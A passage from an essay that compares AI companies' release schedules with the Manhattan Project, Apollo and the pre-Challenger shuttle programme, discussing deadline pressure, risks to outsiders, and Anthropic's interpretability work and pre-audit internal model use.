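The US government's Genesis order calls for an AI effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The energy secretary, Chris Wright, also compared the mission with Apollo, the American Institute of Physics reported. Both comparisons are about mobilising scientists, not the risks that people took to meet a date.

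There are good reasons to extend the comparison to those risks. AI companies are racing capable rivals, as NASA and the Soviet designers were, and some of their managers know of hazards they have not yet removed. Much of the harm from a serious failure would also fall on outsiders, as the fallout from Trinity did. If AI executives bear only a small share of that loss, the worked model implies they could take large risks on any date, so removing the dates would not help much.

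The comparison is weaker in other respects. The Trinity test happened at one moment, and everyone present could tell whether it had worked, but people disagree about what AGI means and may never agree on the day it arrived. Altman and Pachocki prefer to compare AI with electricity, which reached American homes gradually and unevenly. The electricity comparison fits China's adoption targets quite well, but it also makes AI sound less dangerous, which is in their company's interest. It fits less well with their own expectation that AI research done by AI will soon determine the pace of progress.

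### Where the shuttle's flight rate fits better

The schedule for models that companies release every few months is more like the shuttle's before Challenger than the R-16's or Apollo's. Few AI companies have promised a certain number of models a year, but customers and competitors expect a steady supply, so the pressure to release another returns after each success. The main danger of frequent flights or releases is that people start the next one before they have learned enough from the last. NASA, for example, got its last O-ring evidence too late for Challenger's main readiness review.

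Anthropic has acknowledged a similar problem. In its February 2026 goals, it warned that interpretability work, which examines what happens inside a model, was "at risk of taking longer than initial release dates". By October, all its recent safety reports included interpretability evidence, so the pace of releases had not prevented the work, though it is harder to judge from outside how thorough that work was.

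The rules for using a model inside the company were looser. Anthropic promised to audit any significantly more capable model before releasing it to the public. For new internal models, the official responsible for its safety policy "can (and usually will)" allow temporary use before the audit is complete. Mulloy's repeated waivers of the shuttle's launch constraint are an uncomfortable precedent, although an internal model, unlike a launched shuttle, can be stopped at any time. Anthropic said it would examine these decisions in its published Risk Reports. If the reports include dates, outsiders could check whether the exceptions become more common near a release.
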